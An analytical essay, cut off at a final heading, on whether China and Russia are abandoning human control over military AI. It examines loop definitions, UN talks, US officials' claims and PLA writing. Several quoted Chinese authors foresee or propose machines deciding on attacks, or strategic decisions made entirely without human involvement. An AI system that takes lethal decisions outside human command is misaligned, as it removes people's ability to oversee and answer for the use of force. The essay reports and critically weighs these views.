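# Assessing whether rival militaries are abandoning human control over AI

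## What human control over military AI means

Human control over military AI means that people, not software, decide when an armed force uses violence and are accountable for the results. American officials, advisers and arms makers often say that China and Russia will let AI use force without such control, and that the United States must therefore loosen its own limits. Checking the claim about China and Russia requires evidence about their forces and a clear idea of what giving up control would look like. Control does not depend only on whether a person triggers each strike, because a weapon can strike on its own and still do what its commander intended, and a person can trigger every strike with almost no say in what the weapons hit.

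### One munition, three arrangements

Military writers usually describe human control by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks air-defence radars, illustrates this cycle. It is a loitering munition, which circles an area, finds a target and destroys itself by striking it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari describes how the Harpy attacks in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. A crew can launch the Harpy towards an area without knowing where any radar is. The munition orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

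Suppose three air forces buy munitions of this kind and set them up differently. The first keeps a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve each attack. When the munition matches a signal, it sends the match and the position to an operator, who checks them against what else headquarters knows about the place and approves or rejects the attack. The munition keeps circling unless the operator approves. The second puts the *human on the loop*, meaning that a person watches and can stop the weapon. The munition starts its dive without approval, and the operator has until impact to call it off. The third leaves the *human out of the loop*, so no person can intervene after launch. Sari's account of the Harpy includes no step for a person between launch and dive, which puts the real weapon in this third category.

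These arrangements lead to different outcomes when jamming breaks the radio link. If a person has to approve the attack, the munition does not strike the radar. If a person can only veto it, the attack goes ahead because the veto cannot get through, unless the designers made the munition break off when it loses contact. All three air forces could be flying the same airframe with the same warhead. The difference may lie in a software setting, which satellite photographs and military parades will not reveal.

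Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they exercise judgement. An operator who has five seconds to decide and sees only one symbol on a map has too little time and information to use a veto properly. Even with more time, someone who has seen the software be right two hundred times may stop checking it, a habit that researchers call automation bias. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, a contested standard under which people must keep enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene over the use of force.

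### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes close variants of this definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives the common view as selecting and engaging targets "without contemporaneous human input". The word "contemporaneous" matters because people have always contributed something earlier.

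The definition depends on who picks the particular target, not on whether anyone can intervene after launch. An ordinary artillery shell has no human in the loop once it is fired, since nobody can call it back, but the gunner chose what to fire at. A person also chooses the target with *terminal guidance*, which is software that steers a weapon through the last stretch of its flight. If an operator marks one radar on a screen and the drone flies the last kilometre by itself because of jamming, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The American directive uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only the targets or specific target groups an operator has selected.

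*Automatic target recognition* software classifies objects in sensor data as possible targets. It is harder to categorize because it may advise a person or trigger an attack. Sari's example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In one mode, it learns the features of a type of target before the strike and then compares them with its camera images. A brochure that advertises target recognition does not establish whether the software in service advises a person or triggers an attack.

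In September 2026, governments at the United Nations agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. In an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the talks explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designer intended. On this reading, people have chosen the target if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but the weapon falls within the definition if they name only a class, such as hostile radars, and the system finds the members of that class.

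On this reading, a munition that can run without approval is an autonomous weapon even if its owner always keeps a person in the loop. Owning such weapons therefore doesn't prove that a country uses them without human control. Autonomous weapons are even harder to count in networks. Sari points out on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, that one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a distant launcher fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. Nobody can then say in advance which combination of parts is the autonomous weapon.

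The definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both the treaty's members and the expert group decide by consensus, so any state can block a text. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed talks on a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument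 with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The expert group received two more years of work, and according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states put off deciding whether the result will be binding. Wording adopted by consensus is fair evidence of the least that all governments will accept on paper, but it doesn't reliably show what any of them does.

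### Control exercised in advance

A crew that cannot recall a Harpy or approve its strike after launch can still have much control over what it attacks, by limiting its targets, area and flight time beforehand. Suppose the crew loads the signatures of two military radar types, confines the munition to a stretch of coast with no airport, and sets it to destroy itself after two hours. The commander does not know which radar the munition will hit, or whether it will hit one at all, but can say with some confidence what it will not hit. A crew that loads every radar signature on file and lets the munition roam over a whole province until its fuel runs out has little control.

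Governments at the Geneva talks have accepted this idea for some time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, added a limit on the number of engagements. It would also have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission settings without a person, and that people can switch it off in time or it disables itself. As the group prepared to adopt its final report, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

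Lawyers dispute how much these limits achieve, and the dispute affects how to judge a rival. The ICRC (2026) stresses that because the surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike, nobody can determine beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, will be lawful. Only tight limits make such a judgement realistic. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to allow autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. An earlier draft contained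 this restriction, but the version that went to the final session did not.

Sari thinks that the ICRC asks for something impossible. The law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack, but before launch there is no particular object to verify. A commander may be right that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object the sensor detects is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Some of the checking must therefore happen after launch. The system could return the decision to a person, which slows the attack and removes much of the reason for using the system. It could weigh expected civilian harm itself, but Sari says current systems cannot do this well enough. Or it could call off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed, which would limit its usefulness.

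Control in advance means setting the class of target, the place and the time. This is close to choosing the target itself when the target is an emitting air-defence radar, because few other things give off the same signal. It is much further from that when the targets are people or ordinary vehicles. The limits are recorded in mission files and orders that outsiders seldom see, so outsiders cannot conclude that control has gone because a weapon lacks an "approve" button, or that it remains because a foreign ministry says so.

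### Where control can be kept or lost

People can lose control over the planning and command of operations as well as over a single attack. Sari describes the targeting cycle that NATO forces use: political guidance sets which kinds of target may be attacked, staff find and study candidates, others check the intelligence and the law, and commanders rank the remaining targets. Decision-support software can now do parts of this work by producing assessments and recommendations. If it draws up the target list, a pilot may approve every strike but choose only among the software's options, without seeing what it left out. The UN definition does not cover such software. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for peace research, notes that the draft definition then before the expert group would not cover decision-support tools of the kind that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. At this level, people can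 lose *command authority*, the right and duty of a human commander to take the final decision and answer for it.

Nuclear release, the decision to fire nuclear weapons, needs separate treatment because it involves very few people and one mistake could be irreversible. Software that could order a launch on its own would be the clearest loss of control. Control would also be lost, less visibly, if a leader had only minutes to act on a computer's warning and no independent way to check it, even though a human would still give the order.

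Evidence about human control at one level is weak evidence about control at another. Analysts can't learn who can order a nuclear launch from a country's large order of anti-radar drones, or how its drones choose their targets from its leader's pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

### More autonomy and abandoned control

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Sari notes that during an engagement it searches, judges the threat, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no input from an operator. It therefore meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Few people would say that the US Navy abandoned human control by deploying it. Guns of this type have mostly been used against missiles and aircraft, in places with hardly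 any civilians.

*Abandonment* should mean something narrower than autonomy, namely giving up a human decision that the state used to require or says it requires. An accusation of abandonment therefore needs evidence that the state has departed from its past practice or a public commitment. For example, a government abandons human control if it declares that an officer approves every strike on people and its army then fields drones that strike people without approval. Fielding a new drone with better target recognition does not by itself amount to abandonment.

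Cases are difficult to assess when a military changes the point at which a person decides what to attack. Suppose an air force stops requiring approval for each strike on a radar. If it also limits the munition to a few target signatures, a small area and a short flight, the commander now makes the decision at launch and can still foresee the result. If it instead widens the area and the target list, there may be no point at which anyone decides what to attack. The 2025 draft provides a usable way to distinguish these cases, because it would ban the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Applying this test to a foreign military requires knowing the limits it sets on a weapon's use as well as the weapon itself.

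A drawback of this definition is that a state that never kept a person in charge of some decision, and never claimed to, cannot abandon that control, though its weapons may be more dangerous than those of a state that broke a promise. Abandonment refers to change and broken commitments, so how dangerous a weapon is must be judged separately. But the definition is fair between countries, since the same two baselines apply to the United States, China and Russia.

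A claim that a rival has abandoned human control, or soon will, may rest on several kinds of reasoning. *Observation* means relying on evidence of what the rival has built, ordered, written or done. *Worst-case planning* means preparing for the most harmful thing the rival could do, with or without evidence that it is doing it. *Mirror imaging* means assuming that the rival reasons and will act as one's own side does or would. For example, an official who would drop the approval step under pressure expects Beijing to drop it too. Holding an *enemy image* means assuming, by contrast, that the rival lacks the scruples and limits of one's own side.

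## Turn the claim about rivals into something that can be checked

American officials and contractors have warned about rivals' AI weapons for years, but their claims differ. Some describe weapons that Chinese firms advertise, while others describe the morals of whole societies. Listeners can easily take both to mean that China and Russia already let machines kill without permission. Checking the claim starts with each speaker's exact words and the evidence they gave.

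### What officials and companies have said

On 5 November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, addressed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body chartered by Congress. The Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, has two sentences about Chinese drone sales. In one, Esper said the Chinese government was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. In the other, he said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including in lethal strikes. He did not say who was buying the drones advertised as autonomous, and he offered no evidence beyond the advertising.

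Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) merged the two sentences under a headline about China exporting "killer robots" to the region. It reported that Esper had acknowledged sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight", which changed "advertised as capable" to "capable". The article also added an example that is not in Esper's prepared speech, the Blowfish A3, a helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan.

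The same drone appears in the commission's 2021 final report. In NSCAI's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners write that China exports armed drones with autonomous functions. Their example is the Blowfish A3, which they say its maker advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes, and their endnote cites the Defense One article. Esper, Defense One and the commission are all repeating the same sales pitch, so they count as one source rather than three.

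The commissioners also found "little evidence" that American competitors have equally rigorous procedures for designing and using such weapons lawfully. In the text below that judgement, they make the stronger claim that Russia and China "likely do not have" equivalent procedures. They argue that neither country has published a counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy and that both countries' processes are "secret, if they exist at all". They add, citing a Forbes article, that Russia sent poorly performing ground robots with limited autonomous functions into combat in Syria. That is evidence more about how well Russia tests its equipment than about who approves an attack.

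The commissioners argued against a global ban, writing that "commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones." They cited no source for this claim. They also argued that nobody could verify a ban, because inspectors would need access to the code inside the weapons at short notice. This is a good reason not to rely on a promise, but it does not show that Russia or China would break one. But the commissioners did want Russia and China to pledge that only humans will authorize nuclear use, and thought such pledges could be stabilizing even though nobody could verify them.

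On 20 July 2023, Lieutenant General Richard Moore, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, answered a question about autonomous warfare at a Hudson Institute event, *Sharpening the Air Force’s Cyber and Spectrum Edge* (2023). Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries’ because of ‘Judeo-Christian society’* (2023) quotes him as saying "we have a moral compass. Not everybody does". He added that others are "willing to go for the ends" regardless. These words describe character and mention no weapon or order, so no manual or wreckage could prove them wrong.

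Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told a 2025 conference that China can be "much more unbridled" than the United States and that "they're more reckless than we are." According to the transcript, the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), he was talking about national security in general, mentioned cyber operations in particular, and cited no incident. On the same panel, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that China could catch up by using techniques "that we might not do". He was comparing the two countries' AI industries, not their rules for firing weapons.

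Michael went further in March 2026, while explaining the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. On the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he said that the Chinese were stealing American AI models: "They're going to unguard rail them and use them against us." This is a prediction about software safeguards, not about whether a person would approve an attack. Michael's examples of the need for autonomy were defensive. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* recounts one in which the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. He gave Pirate Wires (2026) another, in which hundreds of drones descend on a base where people are asleep. Both examples support defences that fire faster than people can, and neither depends on China's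 rules. The United States would have the same 90 seconds to stop the missile even if a Chinese general had personally ordered the launch.

Other warnings are about numbers. The Department of War's July 2026 memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* states that adversaries "produce millions of unmanned systems each year". The term "unmanned system" covers both drones that a soldier steers by hand and drones that pick their own targets, so the figure doesn't show whether rivals are giving up human control.

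The speakers also wanted different things. The commissioners opposed a treaty but endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgement must be involved in decisions to take life. Esper wanted faster investment, and described a tank whose software finds the enemy while a "man in the loop" decides whether to fire. Michael did want fewer restrictions, but he was fighting those in a supplier's terms of service.

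### Who disputes it

The commission's early critics mostly attacked its recommendations rather than its beliefs about China and Russia. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes autonomous weapons. She said in a Reuters story, republished as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, that the focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". The campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, predicted grave violations of international law in BBC News' *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. Both could be right even if the commission's beliefs about its rivals were all true. The experts Stars and Stripes (2023) quoted against Moore, however, challenged his premise, arguing that people from many religious and ethical traditions can work through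 the dilemmas of AI.

A statement by a member of Trump's own cabinet is more direct evidence against the claim. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in their talks that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement cannot show what Chinese officers do, but it gives outsiders a promise they can hold both countries to.

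Some analysts think such promises can hold when they serve the interests of the states that make them. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) describes keeping humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons as the most important interest that Washington and Beijing share. It proposes that the two governments work out how to implement and verify their earlier agreement on this.

Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese specialists take human control seriously. The Strategist's *China military watch*, published by an Australian defence institute, said it was "not clear" whether China considers the ethical and legal questions that Western militaries debate. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) describes unofficial US-China talks on a shared glossary of AI terms. The Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control more concretely, while the Americans'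 terminology left the concept out. This is weak evidence about Chinese practice, because a glossary does not bind an army, but it suggests that some Chinese specialists have thought about the problem.

A state's refusal to accept international rules does not help to settle whether it has given up human control, because the same reasoning would show that the United States has given it up too. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) puts the two countries on the same side before the November review conference. The United States and China also declined to join the declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

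### Five propositions and their signs

The general claim contains five propositions, each of which needs its own evidence:

- *Permission*: doctrine permits machines to decide on attacks.
- *Capability*: weapons able to do so exist.
- *Fielding*: the armed forces have these weapons in service.
- *Use*: they use them without a person approving each attack.
- *Wartime abandonment*: the state would drop its limits under the pressure of war.

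Proof that a military has an autonomous weapon does not prove that it permits autonomous use, or the reverse. A navy may own a drone with an autonomous mode that its rules forbid, and a general staff may permit a system that its engineers cannot yet build.

An order or manual in force that lets a system choose and attack targets without approval would confirm *permission*. A binding rule that requires approval would refute it, but only for the targets the rule covers. Military journals are often public, but an officer's article is an argument, not an order, and the orders are mostly secret. The commission treated secrecy as a sign that rules might be missing. But if the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would hide strict rules as readily as lax ones, outsiders cannot tell from its silence which it has. Even a confirmed permission might not set China apart, since the Pentagon's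 directive allows lethal autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding.

*Capability* is the easiest proposition to confirm. One well-documented test in which a weapon found and struck a target nobody had picked would be enough, as would software recovered from a wreck. A brochure would not, because manufacturers have an interest in exaggerating. Nobody can realistically refute the proposition for a whole country, which may have secret programmes, but engineers can refute it for one model by taking apart a captured example and finding that it cannot recognize targets by itself. Capability is also the least incriminating of the five propositions. The Phalanx and the Harpy already select and attack targets on their own, so a similar Chinese weapon would give China a capability that the United States and Israel already have.

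Evidence of *fielding* includes deliveries to specific units, contracts that state quantities, training courses for crews and wreckage from combat. A cancelled order is evidence against it, and so is a weapon that sells only abroad. Esper's remark was about manufacturers' sales, and a firm that exports a drone may never have sold one to its own army. Breaking Defense (2019), reporting on the speech, noted that American caution about exporting drones had helped create the demand that China was meeting. That is a commercial explanation and isn't evidence about Chinese doctrine. Outsiders can often see hardware in parades, satellite photographs and procurement notices, but these sources don't show whether it is set to require human approval.

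Most people who hear the general claim probably take it to be about *use*. Mission logs, intercepted orders or the testimony of captured operators could confirm that version. A drone that hits something after jamming has cut its radio link suggests it might be true, but terminal guidance would look the same from outside. Records of operators approving strikes, or drones that regularly break off when they lose contact, would be evidence against it, but only for that weapon and period. Even a confirmed case would not show whether the commander had kept control through limits set in advance.

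This kind of evidence comes mainly from wars. Russia's war in Ukraine has produced wreckage, prisoners and footage. There is much less evidence on China, and Michael himself said on All-In that its military has little experience of conflict. Analysts studying China's use of such weapons have to rely largely on exercises, in which commanders may follow stricter rules than they would in a war.

### Why the wartime claim is a forecast

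Observers cannot tell from a state's present practice whether it would drop its limits in wartime. Suppose that two navies buy anti-ship drones and require an officer to approve every attack. Both navies' drones have a setting that lets them attack without approval. In the third week of a war, jamming cuts the link to most of the drones. One navy uses the setting, while the other does not and accepts that many of its drones will be useless. Until that week, the two navies' purchases, manuals and exercises could have been identical. Even a spy in the admirals' offices might not have learned what each navy would do, because the admirals may not have decided.

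A state is more likely to abandon human control if it has sealed orders that hand the decision to machines once communications fail, holds exercises that rehearse the change, or stocks far more munitions than its available operators could supervise. It is less likely to do so if it kept restrictions in an earlier war even though they put it at a disadvantage. But commanders can ignore contingency orders, and an army that removes the human approval step may restore it after its drones hit its own troops. Only a war would test the forecast, and the result would apply to that war alone.

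A forecast must also be specific enough that someone could later mark it right or wrong. "China would abandon human control" is too vague. A better version is that within 60 days of the start of a war over Taiwan, the PLA will let munitions attack crewed ships without an officer's approval of each target. The word "abandon" also assumes that the PLA requires such approval now.

Forecasters usually expect militaries to abandon human control because of pressure to move faster, which affects every country. The commissioners wrote that "states" could come under growing pressure to field untested systems quickly and leave less time for human oversight. The Strategist's analysts similarly expected faster warfare to drive "military forces" to let machines "control and even decide". A forecaster who singles out China or Russia needs a further reason to think that they would abandon human control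 sooner than the United States.

### Sorting the statements

The table matches each statement to the proposition that its words come closest to asserting.

| Speaker and year | What the speaker asserted | Proposition | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esper, 2019 | Chinese firms sell drones advertised as fully autonomous | Capability | Advertising |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Rivals probably lack equivalent procedures | Permission, indirectly | No published policy |
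| NSCAI, 2021 | China exports armed drones with autonomous functions | Capability | A press report of Esper's speech |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Russia used robots with limited autonomy in Syria | Fielding, of limited autonomy only | A press report |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Chinese and Russian commitments would probably be empty | Nearest to wartime abandonment | No source cited |
| Moore, 2023 | Some others lack a moral compass | None | American society's values |
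| Rozanski, 2025 | China is more reckless | None | No incident cited |
| Michael, 2026 | China will strip safeguards from stolen models | None; a forecast about software | Alleged theft |
| Department of War, 2026 | Adversaries make millions of unmanned systems a year | None; a production figure | A total |
| Bessent, 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved | Against permission | The leaders' talks |

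None of these statements asserts *use*, meaning that China or Russia already attacks without a person approving each strike. Listeners may infer it when they hear that a drone can attack on its own and that a rival supposedly has no scruples. The broadest remarks are the hardest to check. Rozanski's could be tested if he named a weapon that China operates with fewer restrictions than the United States places on a comparable one.

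## Read what Chinese military writing says about AI and command

The PLA keeps most of its orders on the use of force secret, so foreign analysts read what it publishes: leaders' speeches, a strategy textbook for senior officers, and an official newspaper that in 2025 printed about 2,500 articles touching on AI. If the reader tracks who wrote each passage and with what authority, this material shows what the PLA has been willing to print and for how long. It can't settle whether the PLA permits machines to decide on attacks.

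### The third stage of modernization

*Intelligentized warfare* is the PLA's term for war shaped by AI, and Chinese theorists place it third in a sequence, after mechanization and informatization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organization RAND, describes each stage as building on the last. Mechanization gives the PLA tanks, ships and aircraft in the numbers and quality that other major militaries have. Informatization connects them and turns what they detect and do into digital data. The PLA then needs AI to manage the vast amounts of data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. In 2020, Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs its Central Military Commission, named the three stages together as steps towards a world-class military by mid-century.

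The idea entered official documents gradually. In *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, Iida compares two Chinese defence white papers. In 2015 the government wrote that war was moving towards informatization, and in 2019 it added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

Chinese authors disagree about how much AI will change warfare. Li Shijiang and his co-authors at the PLA's National Defence University compare AI with gunpowder and steam power, which made older kinds of army obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the army's infantry college, call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare, which makes it an upgrade of the existing kind. Iida traces the disagreement to how capable they expect AI to become. Authors who think AI will soon match or surpass human intelligence expect a new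 kind of war, while those who think it will remain an aid to people expect a better version of the present kind. These expectations probably also determine how much authority an author would give a machine.

Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, writes in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that PLA strategists mainly want AI to work out which parts of an enemy's information network to attack in order to paralyse the rest of its force. American readers tend to picture swarms of killer drones instead. The software Dahm describes may never fire a weapon, though it would shape the target list that a commander approves.

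Most authors expect command to combine people and machines. Xu Chunlei and two colleagues, whom Iida cites, describe present command systems as tools outside the commander's head that gather and pass on information. In their account, future systems would be a "command brain" fused with the human brain, and the two would decide jointly. Authors usually assign people the work that needs creativity and flexibility, and machines the work that needs speed, precision and endurance. It is harder to find out who prevails when the two disagree. Iida counted three competing Chinese terms for this kind of joint decision and took this as a sign that the authors had not reached a consensus.

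### Rank the documents before quoting them

The most authoritative documents come from the Party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission's "military strategic guidelines" are China's actual military strategy, but it has not published them in recent years. What outsiders get from this level is short and general: reports to Party congresses, white papers and accounts of Xi's speeches. (Chinese diplomats' papers for the UN are official too, but they address other governments and do not instruct the PLA.)

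Xi spoke about military AI on 30 July 2026 to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the PLA "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". For "intelligent", Xinhua's Chinese-language report uses *zhinenghua*, which specialists translate as "intelligentized". The speech shows that Xi, whose backing matters most, supports the programme. Neither version of the report mentions whether a person must approve an attack.

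The *Science of Military Strategy* ranks below the leadership's own documents. It is a textbook from the National Defence University, which trains commanders from senior colonel upwards. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, compared the August 2020 edition with the 2017 one. The chapter on war planning has a new section on the "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization as a requirement. But the new section is about "informationized local wars", which are becoming more intelligentized. The textbook describes a trend within the second stage of modernization and does not declare the third stage under way.

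Wuthnow calls the book teaching material rather than "doctrine" as such, although its authors probably had access to the secret guidelines. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force body that published an English translation, ranks it higher, calling it "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy" on the page for its translation series, *ITOW*. Wuthnow's description is safer, since a textbook can teach officers how to think about a decision without authorizing them to take it. The institute made its translation with an automated engine, so anyone whose argument depends on a single word, such as "control" or "autonomous", should check the Chinese.

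*PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, ranks next. Dahm describes the research and opinion in official military media as "far from authoritative guidance", but says publication implies the military establishment's tacit endorsement. Articles by individual officers rank lowest, but many of them appear in *PLA Daily*, so the two are easy to confuse. One signed article is evidence of what its author thinks and what the editors would allow, but a position that dozens of authors repeat in the newspaper for years is better evidence of the institution's view.

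A Chinese military article can mislead when quoted alone. In January 2020, *PLA Daily* published two companion pieces a week apart, one on what intelligentized warfare leaves unchanged and the other on what it changes. By Iida's citations, Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe helped write both. The article on changes, as Dahm summarizes it, forecasts swarms that wear an enemy down and unmanned platforms that lie dormant until something activates them for a surprise attack. The article on constants says that people remain central to war. An American official could accurately quote the passage on dormant platforms as proof that China is giving up human control, and a Chinese diplomat could just as accurately quote the other article as proof that it never will.

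Authors can also attribute to a high-ranking document a claim they found elsewhere. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, presents the 2020 textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" and says it highlights an asymmetry in which "Beijing faces fewer limits" than Washington. Mayer's source for that sentence is a summary of NATO's own AI strategy, and the source for a similar sentence later is a journal article by an American scholar. Mayer quotes no passage of the textbook that relaxes any limit. Wuthnow, who compared the two editions, concluded that the newer one was "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy.

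### How much authority Chinese authors would give machines

Chinese authors disagree about how large a role machines should have in command. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study from an American defence research organization, describes an "ongoing debate" over how the widespread use of AI and autonomy will change war. CNA's analysts expected the PLA to adopt both while it was still exploring how best to use them. Iida found a firmly entrenched view that humans should keep the final say at the higher levels of command, though some authors would give AI a role there too as the technology improves.

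The fullest version of the entrenched view in Iida's study comes from Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, in *PLA Daily*, in April 2019. They divide command into three levels:

- *Tactical.* Intelligent systems should hold command authority in fights such as air defence, missile defence and network defence, because people react too slowly. A human should still command directly where the action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.
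- *Campaign.* Commanders could hand over part of the work of planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources.
- *Strategic.* Humans should keep a firm grip on personnel, on when fighting starts and stops, and on weapons that can cause mass casualties. AI stays in an auxiliary role however good it becomes.

Read narrowly, the tactical proposal is unremarkable, since the US Navy's Phalanx gun already works this way for the same reason. But Yuan and his colleagues also count selecting targets and permitting attacks as parts of tactical command, and they write that this authority is being transferred to AI at an accelerating pace. If the PLA put that into an order, it would confirm that Chinese doctrine lets machines decide on some attacks. The exceptions could then matter a great deal, because a war over Taiwan would be politically sensitive from the start, and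 it is unclear how many tactical decisions Yuan and his colleagues would leave to machines in it.

Other writers expect battle to become too fast for people to keep up. Dong Jianmin argued in a military newspaper in 2019 that the human brain cannot absorb so much fast-changing information, and that decisions made by commanders alone come late and are, in Iida's paraphrase, "ultimately rendered of little use". Li Minghai of the National Defence University went further in *PLA Daily* the same year, foreseeing strategic "neural network decisions", which Iida describes as "entirely without human involvement". Li Fenglei, who works for a state-owned missile maker, predicted "machine-led warfare".

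These are the lines most likely to be quoted at a congressional hearing, but each is somewhat less striking in context. Dong proposed a support system that prompts commanders to decide sooner. Li Minghai's forecast depended on further advances in neural networks, and he also described a nearer-term arrangement in which people make the high-level decisions. Li Fenglei left strategy and the command of campaigns to humans in the rear. An officer who predicts that machines will take over is also not necessarily recommending it. In contrast to all three, Wang Ronghui of the army's armoured forces academy insisted that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare".

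By 2024 the tone had become more practical. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found the writers preoccupied with the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it. *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen it, some by serving officers in an air-defence brigade and a heavy combined-arms brigade. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills" by systems that "can see, understand, learn, and think". The RAND researchers saw little discussion of AI acting outside human control or causing escalation, both common themes in Western writing.

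That gap could mean that PLA officers haven't thought about these dangers, or that they discuss them in documents outsiders don't see. The gap is also only partial. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed over 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found high hopes for AI, but also acknowledgement of malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas and enemy manipulation. The RAND study cautions that journal articles may not represent what PLA units do.

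The missing approval step is weaker evidence that the PLA is giving up control than it looks. According to Dahm, some PLA theorists believe that commanders can build control into a system's design and into prewar plans, so that forces cut off from headquarters still act as intended. This is control in advance, as with the Harpy. An officer who thinks this way could remove the approval step and sincerely deny that he had given up command. Whether he would be right depends on how tight the limits are, and the articles give no figures for that.

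Chen, a Beijing reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, describes a Chinese experiment in which an "AI commander" holds "supreme command authority" over all branches of the PLA, but only in computer war games inside a National Defence University laboratory. Chen also writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. A binding order to that effect would be good evidence against AI holding top-level command, but it would not necessarily cover a drone choosing among radar targets.

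### What one newspaper has repeated since 2018

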